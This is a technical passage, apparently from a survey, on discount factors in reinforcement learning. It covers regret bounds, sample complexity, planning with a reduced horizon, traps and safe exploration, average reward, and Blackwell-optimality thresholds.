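Bayes-optimal policies also learn any countable learnable class, as long as the prior gives every environment some weight. A policy's regret averaged over the prior is at least the prior weight of an environment multiplied by the regret there. Hence

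regret in μ ≤ (average regret) / (prior weight of μ).

If some family of policies learns the class, its average regret goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy's average regret is no larger, so its regret goes to zero in every environment.

We can check this on the two slot machines from the beginning, where the left machine pays 0.6 and the right one has a 1 in 100 chance of always paying 1. Trying the right machine once gives an average regret of 0.99·0.6·(1−γ) = 0.594·(1−γ). We divide this by 0.01, the probability that the right machine is good, to bound the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in that case by 59.4·(1−γ). An agent that never tries the right machine has a regret of 0.4 if it is good. The bound drops below 0.4 once γ exceeds 0.9933, which is exactly where the Bayes-optimal policy starts trying the right machine.

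The argument gives a weak guarantee for environments with little prior weight and none for those with zero prior weight. This matters when success rates can take a continuous range of values, because each exact rate then usually has zero probability. For bandits, and for some more general problems in which one action can give information about another, Fudenberg and He (2026) prove a stronger result in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*. They show that the regret of Bayes-optimal policies goes to zero uniformly, meaning that the worst-case regret over all true success rates goes to zero. The result requires a condition on the prior, which any density that lies between two positive constants satisfies.

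Fudenberg and He need a uniform result because an agent's patience can change the environment it is learning about. For example, a seller choosing a product's quality will consider how willing buyers are to try an unfamiliar product and learn from experience. More patient buyers experiment more, so the seller offers them a different product. It therefore isn't enough for regret to vanish at each fixed quality, because the quality changes with γ.

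Their condition on the prior matters. Fudenberg and He construct a bandit and a prior that puts positive probability on a single value. At some true success rate, every optimal policy for this example pulls an inferior arm forever, no matter how patient the agent is.

Some classes of environments are not learnable under any prior. Traps are the usual reason, but *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example without irreversible actions. From the second step on, an action leads either to a state worth 1 or to a state worth 0, and the agent cannot tell the two states apart. There are two actions, and the two environments in the class differ in which one leads to the state worth 1. Since the agent always sees the same thing, it never gets any evidence about which environment it is in. Its average regret is γ/2, which rises towards 1/2 as γ goes to 1.

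### Letting patience grow instead of time

Another criterion, asymptotic optimality, keeps γ fixed and measures how the agent performs as time goes on. Kosoy prefers to let γ go to 1, arguing that if an agent cares mainly about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now hardly matters. Regret from the first step measures the agent's actual expected utility rather than an arbitrary late part of it.

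An asymptotically optimal agent can still have nearly the maximum regret. At γ = 0.99, only about 0.00004 of the total weight falls after the first thousand steps. An agent that earns no reward for a thousand steps and then acts optimally is asymptotically optimal, but in an environment where it could have earned 1 at every step, its regret is about 0.99996.

Kosoy also points out that an initially ignorant agent needs time to learn, and steep discounting leaves it none. Requiring regret to vanish at a fixed γ would therefore rule out every learner, as the first-step bound shows. In the model in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), a strategy that has any chance of learning the whole truth is not optimal at any fixed discount factor below 1, except perhaps at some special parameter values. But for an infinitely patient agent, learning the truth and then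 acting on it achieves the best possible long-run average.

An obvious complaint is that a real agent has one discount factor, and a limit says nothing about it. A result that gives the speed of convergence partly answers this. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers agents that cannot see their rewards directly but can estimate them by experiment. One example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, and doesn't know at first which metal is heavier. Kosoy proves that for some family of policies the regret is at most a constant times

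∛((1−γ)·ln(1/(1−γ))).

Without the constant, this bound is 0.19 at γ = 0.999 and 0.024 at γ = 0.999999. A rough calculation explains the cube root. Experimenting for N steps adds about N·(1−γ) to the regret and gives estimates that are off by about 1/√N. These two quantities are equal when N is (1−γ)^(−2/3), and each is then (1−γ)^(1/3). When the agent sees its rewards directly, the bound has a square root instead.

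The constant depends on how varied the possible reward functions are, how long an experiment takes, and how much an agent can lose by being in a bad state. Kosoy also warns that the formula describes only the leading term as γ approaches 1. A second term shrinks faster, but it depends on the complexity of the environment and could be very large in realistic problems. The theorem guarantees that regret becomes small as γ approaches 1, but the agent may need to be extremely patient before it does.

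### Algorithms that don't need to know γ

Because π_γ may depend on γ, a designer may have to choose γ before choosing the algorithm. Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of algorithm that need less information about γ. An anytime algorithm does not use γ but has a guarantee for each value of γ. A semi-anytime algorithm receives a lower bound on γ, and its guarantee improves as the bound rises.

UCB, the algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward, is anytime. For the two arms in the previous section, whose averages differ by 0.25, its total regret over m steps is at most 2 + 32·ln m. We can turn this into a discounted bound by using the interpretation of γ as a chance of survival. Normalised regret is 1−γ times the expected total regret before death, and the agent lives 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Because the logarithm flattens out, the average of the bound over all possible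 lifetimes is no more than the bound at the average lifetime. Therefore

normalised regret ≤ (1−γ)·(2 + 32·ln(1/(1−γ))).

At γ = 0.999 this is 0.22, which is almost uninformative, since always pulling the worse arm would give a regret of only 0.25. At γ = 0.9999 it is 0.03, and at γ = 0.999999 it is 0.0004. The agent behaves identically in all three cases.

Hedge needs γ to set how strongly it reacts to past losses. Such an algorithm can often be made anytime by restarting it at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with settings for a run twice as long as the last. This doubling trick works for equally weighted steps because restarting does no lasting harm. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that in this case it multiplies Hedge's regret bound by at most about 3.4.

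*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds for all discount factors at once in a related problem, where the discount weights apply to past losses. This is useful because the right factor depends on how fast the environment is changing, which a learner rarely knows. The method uses the fact that any list of weights that never increases with the age of the loss is a mixture of equal weights over recent intervals of different lengths. An algorithm with low regret on every interval therefore has low discounted regret for every discount factor.

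The simplest semi-anytime algorithm explores for a number of steps based on the lower bound for γ, then commits to the option that looked best. If the true γ is higher than the lower bound, exploration sacrifices an even smaller share of the total discounted reward than planned, but the chance of picking the wrong option stays the same. Raising the lower bound allows more exploration, which reduces that chance.

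Bayes-optimal policies can have this property too. Fudenberg and He let the agent plan with one discount factor while a judge evaluates its performance with another. Under their condition on the prior, regret still goes to zero as the agent becomes patient, provided the judge's horizon is at least some fixed fraction of the agent's; it can also be much longer. The agent can still settle on the wrong arm forever, and a very patient judge would count the whole loss, but the chance of a serious mistake goes to zero as the agent's γ goes to 1.

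An anytime algorithm is not always possible. Kosoy's example is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can avoid traps by asking an adviser to act for it. Suppose an algorithm that ignores γ has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in its first thousand steps. That chance stays at 1% however patient the agent is, so its regret cannot go to zero. For its regret to vanish, an anytime algorithm would have to avoid every risk forever, while a semi-anytime algorithm can become more cautious as the lower bound on γ rises.

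### Other families of discount functions

Kosoy's 2019 bounds are for exponential weights, but taking a limit only requires a family of discount functions that spreads the weight more and more thinly. One way to build such a family is to take any decreasing curve with a finite area under it and stretch it along the time axis. Stretching a flat block gives equal weights over ever longer lifetimes, while an exponential curve gives exponential weights with γ going to 1.

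| Weights, counted from the agent's start | Limit | Share of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ^(t−1) | γ → 1 | 1−γ |
| Equal over m steps | m → ∞ | 1/m |
| Squared hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ(t−1))² | κ → 0 | about κ |
| Power, t^(−β) | β → 1 from above | about β−1 |

For the fair coin, the hindsight regret under any of these weights is √(Σw²)/Σw times a factor between 1/(2√2) and 1/2. This ratio goes to zero exactly when the largest share of the total weight on any single step goes to zero. Equal weights over 100 steps give a regret of about 0.040. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 has a regret of about 0.028, the same as with equal weights over 199 steps.

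A policy whose regret vanishes under one family of discounts often does so under the others. Suppose a single anytime policy has an average regret over the first m steps that goes to zero as m grows. Any non-increasing weights are a mixture of equal weights over the first m steps, for different values of m. Yang and colleagues use the same fact, except that here the runs of equal weights go forwards from the start. The policy's regret therefore also vanishes under the exponential, squared hyperbolic and power families, because in each limit the mixture puts nearly all its weight on long runs. In bandits the reverse also holds. With γ = 1 − 1/m, each of the first m steps keeps at least 1/e of the first step's weight, so the average regret over those steps is at most e times the discounted regret.

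Leike considers an agent that is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its later choices approach the best possible in expectation under a suitable discount function. He proves that if the agent can also always recover from its mistakes, its total regret over m steps, with every step weighted equally, grows more slowly than m. The discount function must give every step some weight, must not oscillate, and must not have a horizon that grows too fast. Exponential weights at a fixed γ meet all three conditions. So an agent that explores enough can have vanishing regret when every step counts equally, even though its regret by its own weights can never vanish.

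Repeated episodes have a similar effect. The algorithm in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* plays many episodes with the same discount function and uses what it learned in earlier ones. Its average regret falls with experience. Every episode counts equally, so regret from the first one has less effect on the average as more episodes are played.

Leike's condition about oscillation is needed because regret can stay high even when each step's share of the total weight goes to zero. The earlier policy, which pulls the bad one of two machines on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has average regret over the first m steps that goes to zero as m grows. Its exponentially discounted regret also goes to zero as γ goes to 1. Now suppose the first n of those steps have equal weight and all other steps have none. Each step's share goes to zero as n grows, but the policy earns nothing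 on any step that has weight, so its regret is 1 for every n.

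## What a lower discount rate costs

Regret vanishes only as the discount rate goes to zero, but making an agent more patient also has drawbacks. A patient agent may need far more experience before it acts well, and it relies on predictions about the distant future, which it can easily get wrong.

### How much experience an agent needs

Theorists usually study this question in Markov decision processes, environments with a finite set of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, count the steps at which an agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the best policy from the same state. They prove that for any algorithm there is an environment, with S states and A actions, in which the number of such steps can reach about

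S·A / (ε²·(1−γ)³),

leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence. They also describe an algorithm that nearly matches this figure when each action has at most two possible results. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the count by a thousand.

The environment in their proof shows where the cube comes from. The agent waits in a starting state for about 1/(1−γ) steps and then picks an action. The action leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives none. The agent stays there for about another 1/(1−γ) steps before the cycle repeats. All actions but one have a 1/2 chance of leading to the good state, and the best action has a chance of 1/2 + 16ε(1−γ). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.516 at γ = 0.99. Detecting an advantage that is ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many tries. Each wait is also ten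 times longer, and every step of it counts as poor if the agent will choose badly at the end.

Much of this increase is a matter of units. Here ε refers to total discounted reward, whose maximum is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the same ε is a much stricter demand on the patient agent. If we fix the error in normalised value instead, and call it e, then ε = e/(1−γ) and the count becomes

S·A / (e²·(1−γ)).

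This grows only tenfold. The better action now has the same advantage at every γ, and only the waits get longer.

Even so, regret does not vanish in this worst case, because the agent's horizon also grows tenfold and the poor steps take up as large a share of it as before. This is consistent with the results on learnable classes, which fix a set of environments before letting γ go to 1. Lattimore and Hutter's environment changes with γ. The stays in it lengthen as γ rises, so the agent never gets more tries within its horizon. If each stay lasted ten steps regardless of γ, an agent with γ = 0.999 would have about a hundred times as many tries as one with γ = 0.9.

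*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that a learner can need fewer samples than in the worst case if the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. The learner has a simulator that shows a possible result of any action in any state. Let H be the total reward that an agent following the best policy loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs about S·A·H/(ε²·(1−γ)²) samples, whereas the worst-case figure has (1−γ)³ in the denominator. In normalised units this is S·A·H/e², which does not depend on γ. If H is 20, this is lower than the worst-case figure when γ exceeds 0.95. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) shows that a learner can achieve the corresponding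 rate for long-run average reward without knowing H in advance.

These results concern agents that maximise expected reward. For agents that dislike or seek risk, a lower discount rate can increase the experience needed by far more. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose attitude to risk has strength β, and cites a lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi that contains the factor e^(|β|/(1−γ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. At |β| = 0.1, this factor is about 2.7 when γ = 0.9 and 22,000 when γ = 0.99. The paper's new algorithms need much less experience than earlier ones, but the amount still grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ).

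### Planning with a smaller γ

A small error in what an agent has learned can matter more over a long horizon. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance of breaking permanently after each step. The agent has never seen it break and believes it never will, so it values the machine as a steady reward of 1 per step. The machine is actually equivalent to a steady reward of 0.92 per step at γ = 0.9, 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and 0.09 at γ = 0.999. If the alternative is a safe 0.6 per step, the error does no harm at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 the agent loses more than half of the maximum reward.

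An agent can protect itself from some errors of this kind by planning as if it were less patient than it is. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between earning 0.6 per step and working unpaid for 20 steps to get a job that it expects to pay 1 per step. It values the job at 0.82 and takes it. If the job actually pays 0.5, the agent gets 0.41. If it had planned with γ = 0.9, it would have valued the job at 0.12 and kept the safe 0.6. But if its prediction had been right, keeping the 0.6 would have lost it 0.22.

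In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. They judged every plan by a true discount factor of 0.99. For each environment, they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs, with ten random actions per run, and estimated the environment from the observed frequencies. They then planned with factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the factor that gave the best plan lay between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

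They explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. At γ = 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so errors about where its actions lead cannot affect its policy. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, their theorem implies that the number of such policies eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best only by chance.

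Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from planning with γ when the true factor is γ_true. With n samples of each action in each state and rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

loss ≤ (γ_true − γ) / ((1−γ_true)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²)·√(ln(2·S·A·P/δ)/(2n)).

P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_true. The second is the loss from errors in the model. This loss grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

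The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. At a true factor of 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100. Planning with 0.9 makes the first term 90. Planning with 0.99 removes that term, but the second stays above 100 until the agent has roughly 250,000 samples of each action in each state. The case for a smaller planning factor therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave a planner a correct model but limited time to simulate it. The planner did best at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 100,000. They credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with showing in 2009 that a short horizon can also help when a model is wrong because it is too simple.

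*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another way to understand a smaller discount factor. Suppose the planner changes its learned model so that, with probability x at each step, the agent jumps to a random state. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The planner therefore makes the same choices as it would with the original model and a discount factor of γ(1−x). Planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 is equivalent to expecting a random jump about once every eleven steps, which roughly allows for uncertainty about where actions lead.

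Many programs learn values without a model of the environment. In temporal-difference learning, the program moves its estimate for each state towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ here has the same effect as keeping γ_true and adding a penalty of

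((γ_true − γ)/(2γ)) · (estimated value)²,

once we rescale the rewards and the size of the updates. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate. This discourages large estimates that come from a few lucky observations.

Amit and colleagues generated 1,000 random grids of 4 by 4 squares, again with a true factor of 0.99. Lower factors gave more accurate values when data were scarce. They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, repeating each setting 20 times and scoring the results by undiscounted reward. Factors around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, but lower factors were generally better with fewer steps, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. Lowering the factor helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. In the grids, an ordinary penalty on the program's parameters worked about as well as a lower factor, so the benefit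 comes from restraining the estimates rather than from impatience itself.

Whether a lower discount factor γ helps also depends on the quality of the data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that lowering γ reduced one algorithm's score on a simulated walking task from 59.6 to 51.5, but raised it from 18.6 to 52.1 when the data included 100 noisy trajectories.

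Researchers have since found ways to shorten the calculation without making the agent less patient. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, a thousand times the usual amount. All four failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, and making the networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem.

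Park and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate depends on the next one, so errors build up from the end of a task towards its beginning. They tested this on a task that required learning a correct sequence of up to 4,096 actions, with γ set to 1. A program that updated each estimate using the one 64 steps ahead made much smaller errors than a program that used the one for the next step. Both were learning the same values, so the improvement came from relying on a shorter series of estimates. Similar changes helped on the robot tasks, though no method mastered all of them.

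In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a program learned to adjust another algorithm's settings, and larger discount factors helped it plan further ahead but made its learning less stable. Most methods that learn a model simulate only 1 to 20 steps with it, because the model's errors compound. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead uses long simulations and stops each one when the model's predictions become too uncertain.

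Ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps is riskier. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at each step, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. Suppose there are 11 steps and the penalty is 100. A learner that counts only the first 11 rewards takes the greedy action every time and ends with −89, while an agent that never takes it ends with 0. More data cannot help, because the learner's objective leaves out the penalty. Looking 64 steps ahead, as Park and colleagues do, avoids this failure because the estimate at the 64th step includes all later rewards.

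### The cost of computing a plan

Even with a perfect model, a patient agent needs more computation. Value iteration, a standard method, starts by setting every state's value to zero. In each sweep, it updates every state's value to that of its best action, which is 1−γ times the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

If the old values are wrong by at most some amount, the new ones are wrong by at most γ times that amount, because the immediate reward is exact. The initial error is at most 1 in normalised value, so after N sweeps it is at most γ^N. To bring it below ε we need

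N ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ),

which is about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) when γ is close to 1. This is also the number of steps ahead that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight, since each sweep extends the plan by one step.

Small errors in value estimates can add up to a large loss. If each estimate may be off by up to ε in either direction, the agent may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γε. It can make this mistake at every step, so it can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ) in total. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.01 of the best therefore requires more accurate estimates when γ is higher.

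| γ | Sweeps for values within 0.01 | Sweeps that guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 985 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 12,199 |

These are upper limits, and in many environments the policy stops changing much earlier. But each sweep has to cover every state, which is impossible in a game like chess. A planner can instead search forward from its current position, but the computation required then grows much faster with the horizon. With two actions at each step and two possible results of each action, there are about a million 10-step paths and a trillion 20-step paths.

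### Traps

Lattimore and Hutter's bound on poor steps can hold even where mistakes are permanent, because it compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current state. Once an agent has ruined all its later rewards, it makes no further mistakes by this measure. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter point out that asymptotic optimality has the same weakness.

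Regret measured from the first step does include the damage, and greater patience cannot remove it. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 per step. Pressing a button permanently sets the reward to 1 per step in one environment and 0 in the other. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before pressing the button. If it presses after n steps, its regret is 0.5·(1−γ^n) in the first environment and 0.5·γ^n in the second. The two regrets add up to 0.5, even if the agent never presses or chooses at random when to press. Its regret is therefore at least 0.25 in one of the two environments, whatever the value of γ.

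A class that contains both environments is therefore not learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the lack of a good theory for such cases a big open question, since the real world is full of traps, most notably death. Classes with traps can still be learnable if the agent can find out about the danger safely, for example by using a simulator to see what the button does without pressing it. Zurek and Chen note that without a simulator, an agent in a general Markov decision process cannot guarantee low regret, since it may get trapped.

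When an agent knows the odds, patience can make it either more careful or less. An action that pays 1 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards is worth 0.65 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.10 at γ = 0.99, so the patient agent prefers the safe 0.5. Another action pays nothing for ten steps, then has a 60% chance of paying 1 per step forever and a 40% chance of leaving the agent with nothing ever again. It is worth 0.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.54 at γ = 0.99, so only the patient agent gives up the safe 0.5 and accepts the 40% risk.

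The danger is greater for an algorithm that explores without considering traps. To make regret vanish, such an algorithm explores more as γ rises. In the earlier rough calculation for agents that must estimate their rewards by experiment, the best number of experiments was about (1−γ)^(−2/3), which is 100 at γ = 0.999 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999999. If each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a trap, the chance of disaster is about 10% with 100 experiments and more than 99.99% with 10,000. If mistakes were reversible, the additional experiments would reduce the patient agent's discounted reward by only a very small fraction.

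Asymptotic optimality requires exploration that is just as dangerous. An agent that never presses the button earns 0.5 per step in the environment where it could have earned 1, and this gap never closes. To be asymptotically optimal in both environments, an agent must therefore be certain to press the button eventually. Since the environments look identical until then, it will also press the button in the environment where doing so is fatal. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter extended this argument to much more general environments.

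Kosoy has proposed two ways of learning despite traps. One, delegative reinforcement learning, relies on an adviser who can avoid the traps. In the other, the agent starts with a set of actions it already knows to be safe and explores using only these. What it learns may show that further actions are safe, and it adds those to the set. For example, a robot could find out how well its wheels grip in the middle of a room before going near the stairs.

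This process may stop before the agent has found a good policy, and Kosoy leaves open what regret bounds it could achieve. But a designer could efficiently calculate in advance whether the process would succeed. A similarly fast test for whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is unlikely to exist, because that problem is NP-hard.

Kosoy suggests a similar treatment for mistakes that lose a lot of reward but can be reversed. Entering the bad state in Lattimore and Hutter's example is one such mistake, since the agent leaves only after about 1/(1−γ) steps. Most regret bounds depend on the worst mistake the agent could make, even if that mistake is easy to avoid. An agent that explored freely where mistakes lose little reward, and cautiously where they lose a lot, might need much less experience than these bounds imply.

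## What breaks when the discount rate is exactly zero

Even if regret shrinks as γ approaches 1, setting γ to exactly 1 usually makes the total reward infinite. Suppose one agent earns 1 at every step, another earns 1 at every second step, and a third earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step. All three collect an infinite total, so the totals can't rank the agents. The normalised value doesn't help, because at γ = 1 it multiplies an infinite total by zero.

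### Average reward

The usual replacement is the average reward, the limit of

(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

as m grows. The three agents have averages of 1, 1/2 and 1, so this criterion ranks the second agent below the first. But it treats the third agent as equal to the first, although the third wasted a million steps. Hutter points out that no finite initial stretch has any influence on the average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his 2007 account of AIXI, adds that an agent can follow any policy at all for the first k steps and the best policy afterwards, and in simple environments its average will be the same for every k.

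An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can therefore explore for any finite time without lowering that average. It can also do nothing for any finite time, so it never has a reason to start acting today rather than tomorrow.

A very low discount rate differs from a rate of exactly zero because the agent still loses value by wasting early steps. If an agent could earn 1 at every step but wastes the first thousand, its regret is 1−γ^1000, which is 0.63 at γ = 0.999 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999999. The regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but it is positive at every γ below 1, so an agent that maximises discounted value does not waste those steps.

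### The patient agent at the row of exits

An exponential agent at the row of exits always leaves as planned, unlike the two-step agent. But its plan gets worse and worse as a guide to what an undiscounted agent should do.

Let t be the number of exits the agent passes before leaving, so the first exit has t = 0. Exit t gives a reward of (t+1)/(t+2), which the agent values at the start at

γ^t·(t+1)/(t+2).

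Walking from exit t to the next one is worthwhile if γ·(t+2)/(t+3) > (t+1)/(t+2), which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/(t+2)².

| γ | Best exit | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | t = 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | t = 8 or t = 9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9999 | t = 98 or t = 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.999999 | t = 998 or t = 999 | 0.998 |

The value approaches 1 as γ rises. But for any given exit, every sufficiently patient agent walks past it, so the policies approach "never leave", which earns nothing.

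The limits t → ∞ and γ → 1 do not commute. If we fix γ below 1 and let t grow, the value of exit t goes to 0. If we first let γ go to 1, the value becomes (t+1)/(t+2), which goes to 1 as t grows. For an agent with γ slightly below 1, the best exit is at t ≈ 1/√(1−γ). This is small enough that γ^t stays close to 1, so the agent loses little by waiting until then. At γ = 1 waiting carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to stop at any particular exit.

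A single reward has no effect on the average, and its normalised value goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The problem remains even if the reward repeats forever. Suppose an agent that leaves at exit t receives (t+1)/(t+2) at every step from then on. Its normalised value is exactly γ^t·(t+1)/(t+2), so the table stays the same. Its average reward is (t+1)/(t+2), which increases with t, so no policy has the highest average.

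Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent to give every step a weight of 1 if, under every policy, the expected reward still to come shrinks to zero. They mention the argument that a separate discount function is then unnecessary, since the environment itself can make late rewards smaller or riskier. They state that an optimal policy exists under this condition, but the exits are a counterexample. When each exit gives its reward only once, the condition holds, because an agent that has left has nothing more to come and an agent that never leaves never gets anything. Yet there is no best exit. A stronger condition would be enough, namely that the most the agent *could* still collect shrinks to zero. The exits fail this condition because that maximum stays close to 1 for as long as the agent keeps walking.

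A long but finite lifetime leads to the same problem. In an example from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows, the agent puts off its holiday longer, and in the limit it works forever and gets no reward.

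Here a good policy for an endless life exists. The agent could work for one day and rest for one, then work for two and rest for four, then three and nine, and so on. After a hundred rounds it would have spent 98.5% of its time resting, and its average reward approaches 1 as the rounds continue. Taking the limit of the best finite plans does not produce this policy.

### Blackwell optimality

In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a criterion that penalises early waste without requiring a particular choice of γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it has the highest discounted value at every γ between that threshold and 1. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps fails this test, because acting well from the start is better at every γ below 1.

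*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, has an example with three actions. The first leads to a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, the second to 10 per step after five, and the third to 11 per step after six. Their normalised values are 2γ², 10γ⁵ and 11γ⁶. The first action is best if γ is below about 0.585, and the second is best from there to about 0.909. The third is best for every higher γ, so it is Blackwell optimal.

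Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. It is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of such a policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, and the best policy then stays the best. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same argument, the discount factors split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

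A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell optimal. For example, earning 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 1/(1−γ). Earning nothing for the first thousand steps and 1 afterwards reduces this to roughly 1/(1−γ) − 1000 when γ is close to 1. Both have the same average, because the average determines only the 1/(1−γ) term. Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 how to compare policies on the later terms too. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) explains that comparing the first n terms is always enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy in an environment with n states.

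### How close to 1 is close enough

If we knew how large γ had to be, Blackwell's theorem would let us find a policy that stays optimal as γ → 1 by solving an ordinary discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which *every* policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell optimal.

Solving a problem at a discount factor where a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal does not guarantee finding a Blackwell-optimal policy, because another policy may tie with it. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among three actions with total discounted rewards of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is Blackwell optimal and is among the best at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so a program that solved the problem there might return the wrong action. The Blackwell discount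 factor is therefore 0.75, because the first action is the only optimal one at every higher γ. Comparing average rewards would not identify the right action, because all three actions end in a state that gives no reward and so have the same average.

Getting the same answer at a few large values of γ does not prove that we have passed the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, in an environment with enough states, the ranking of two policies can reverse at every discount factor in any list we choose.

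They then give a bound that depends only on the size of the problem. Let there be S states, let every transition probability be a multiple of 1/m, and let every reward be a whole number between −r and r, divided by m. A discount rate of

η = 1 / (2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N), with N = 2S−1 and L = 2·S·r·m^(2S)·4^S,

is always low enough. The proof uses the fact that 1 and the last crossing point are both roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together.

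For ten states, probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, and r = 1, this bound gives a discount rate of about 3·10^(−269). Grand-Clément and Petrik can still use it to find a policy in polynomial time by linear programming, because the number of digits in η grows only about as fast as S². But methods such as value iteration, whose running time grows with 1/(1−γ), would not finish in any practical amount of time.

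Later work has improved the bound enormously. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, it is enough that

(1−γ)/γ < 1 / (4·W·M^(n−1)·B),

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects, rounding down if n+1 is odd. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no choice, so we can compare the bounds on the same ten-state problem.

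| Bound | Discount rate that is low enough for any such ten-state environment |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023 | 3·10^(−269) |
| Gaubert and colleagues, 2025 | 2·10^(−16) |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, 2026 | 1·10^(−6) |

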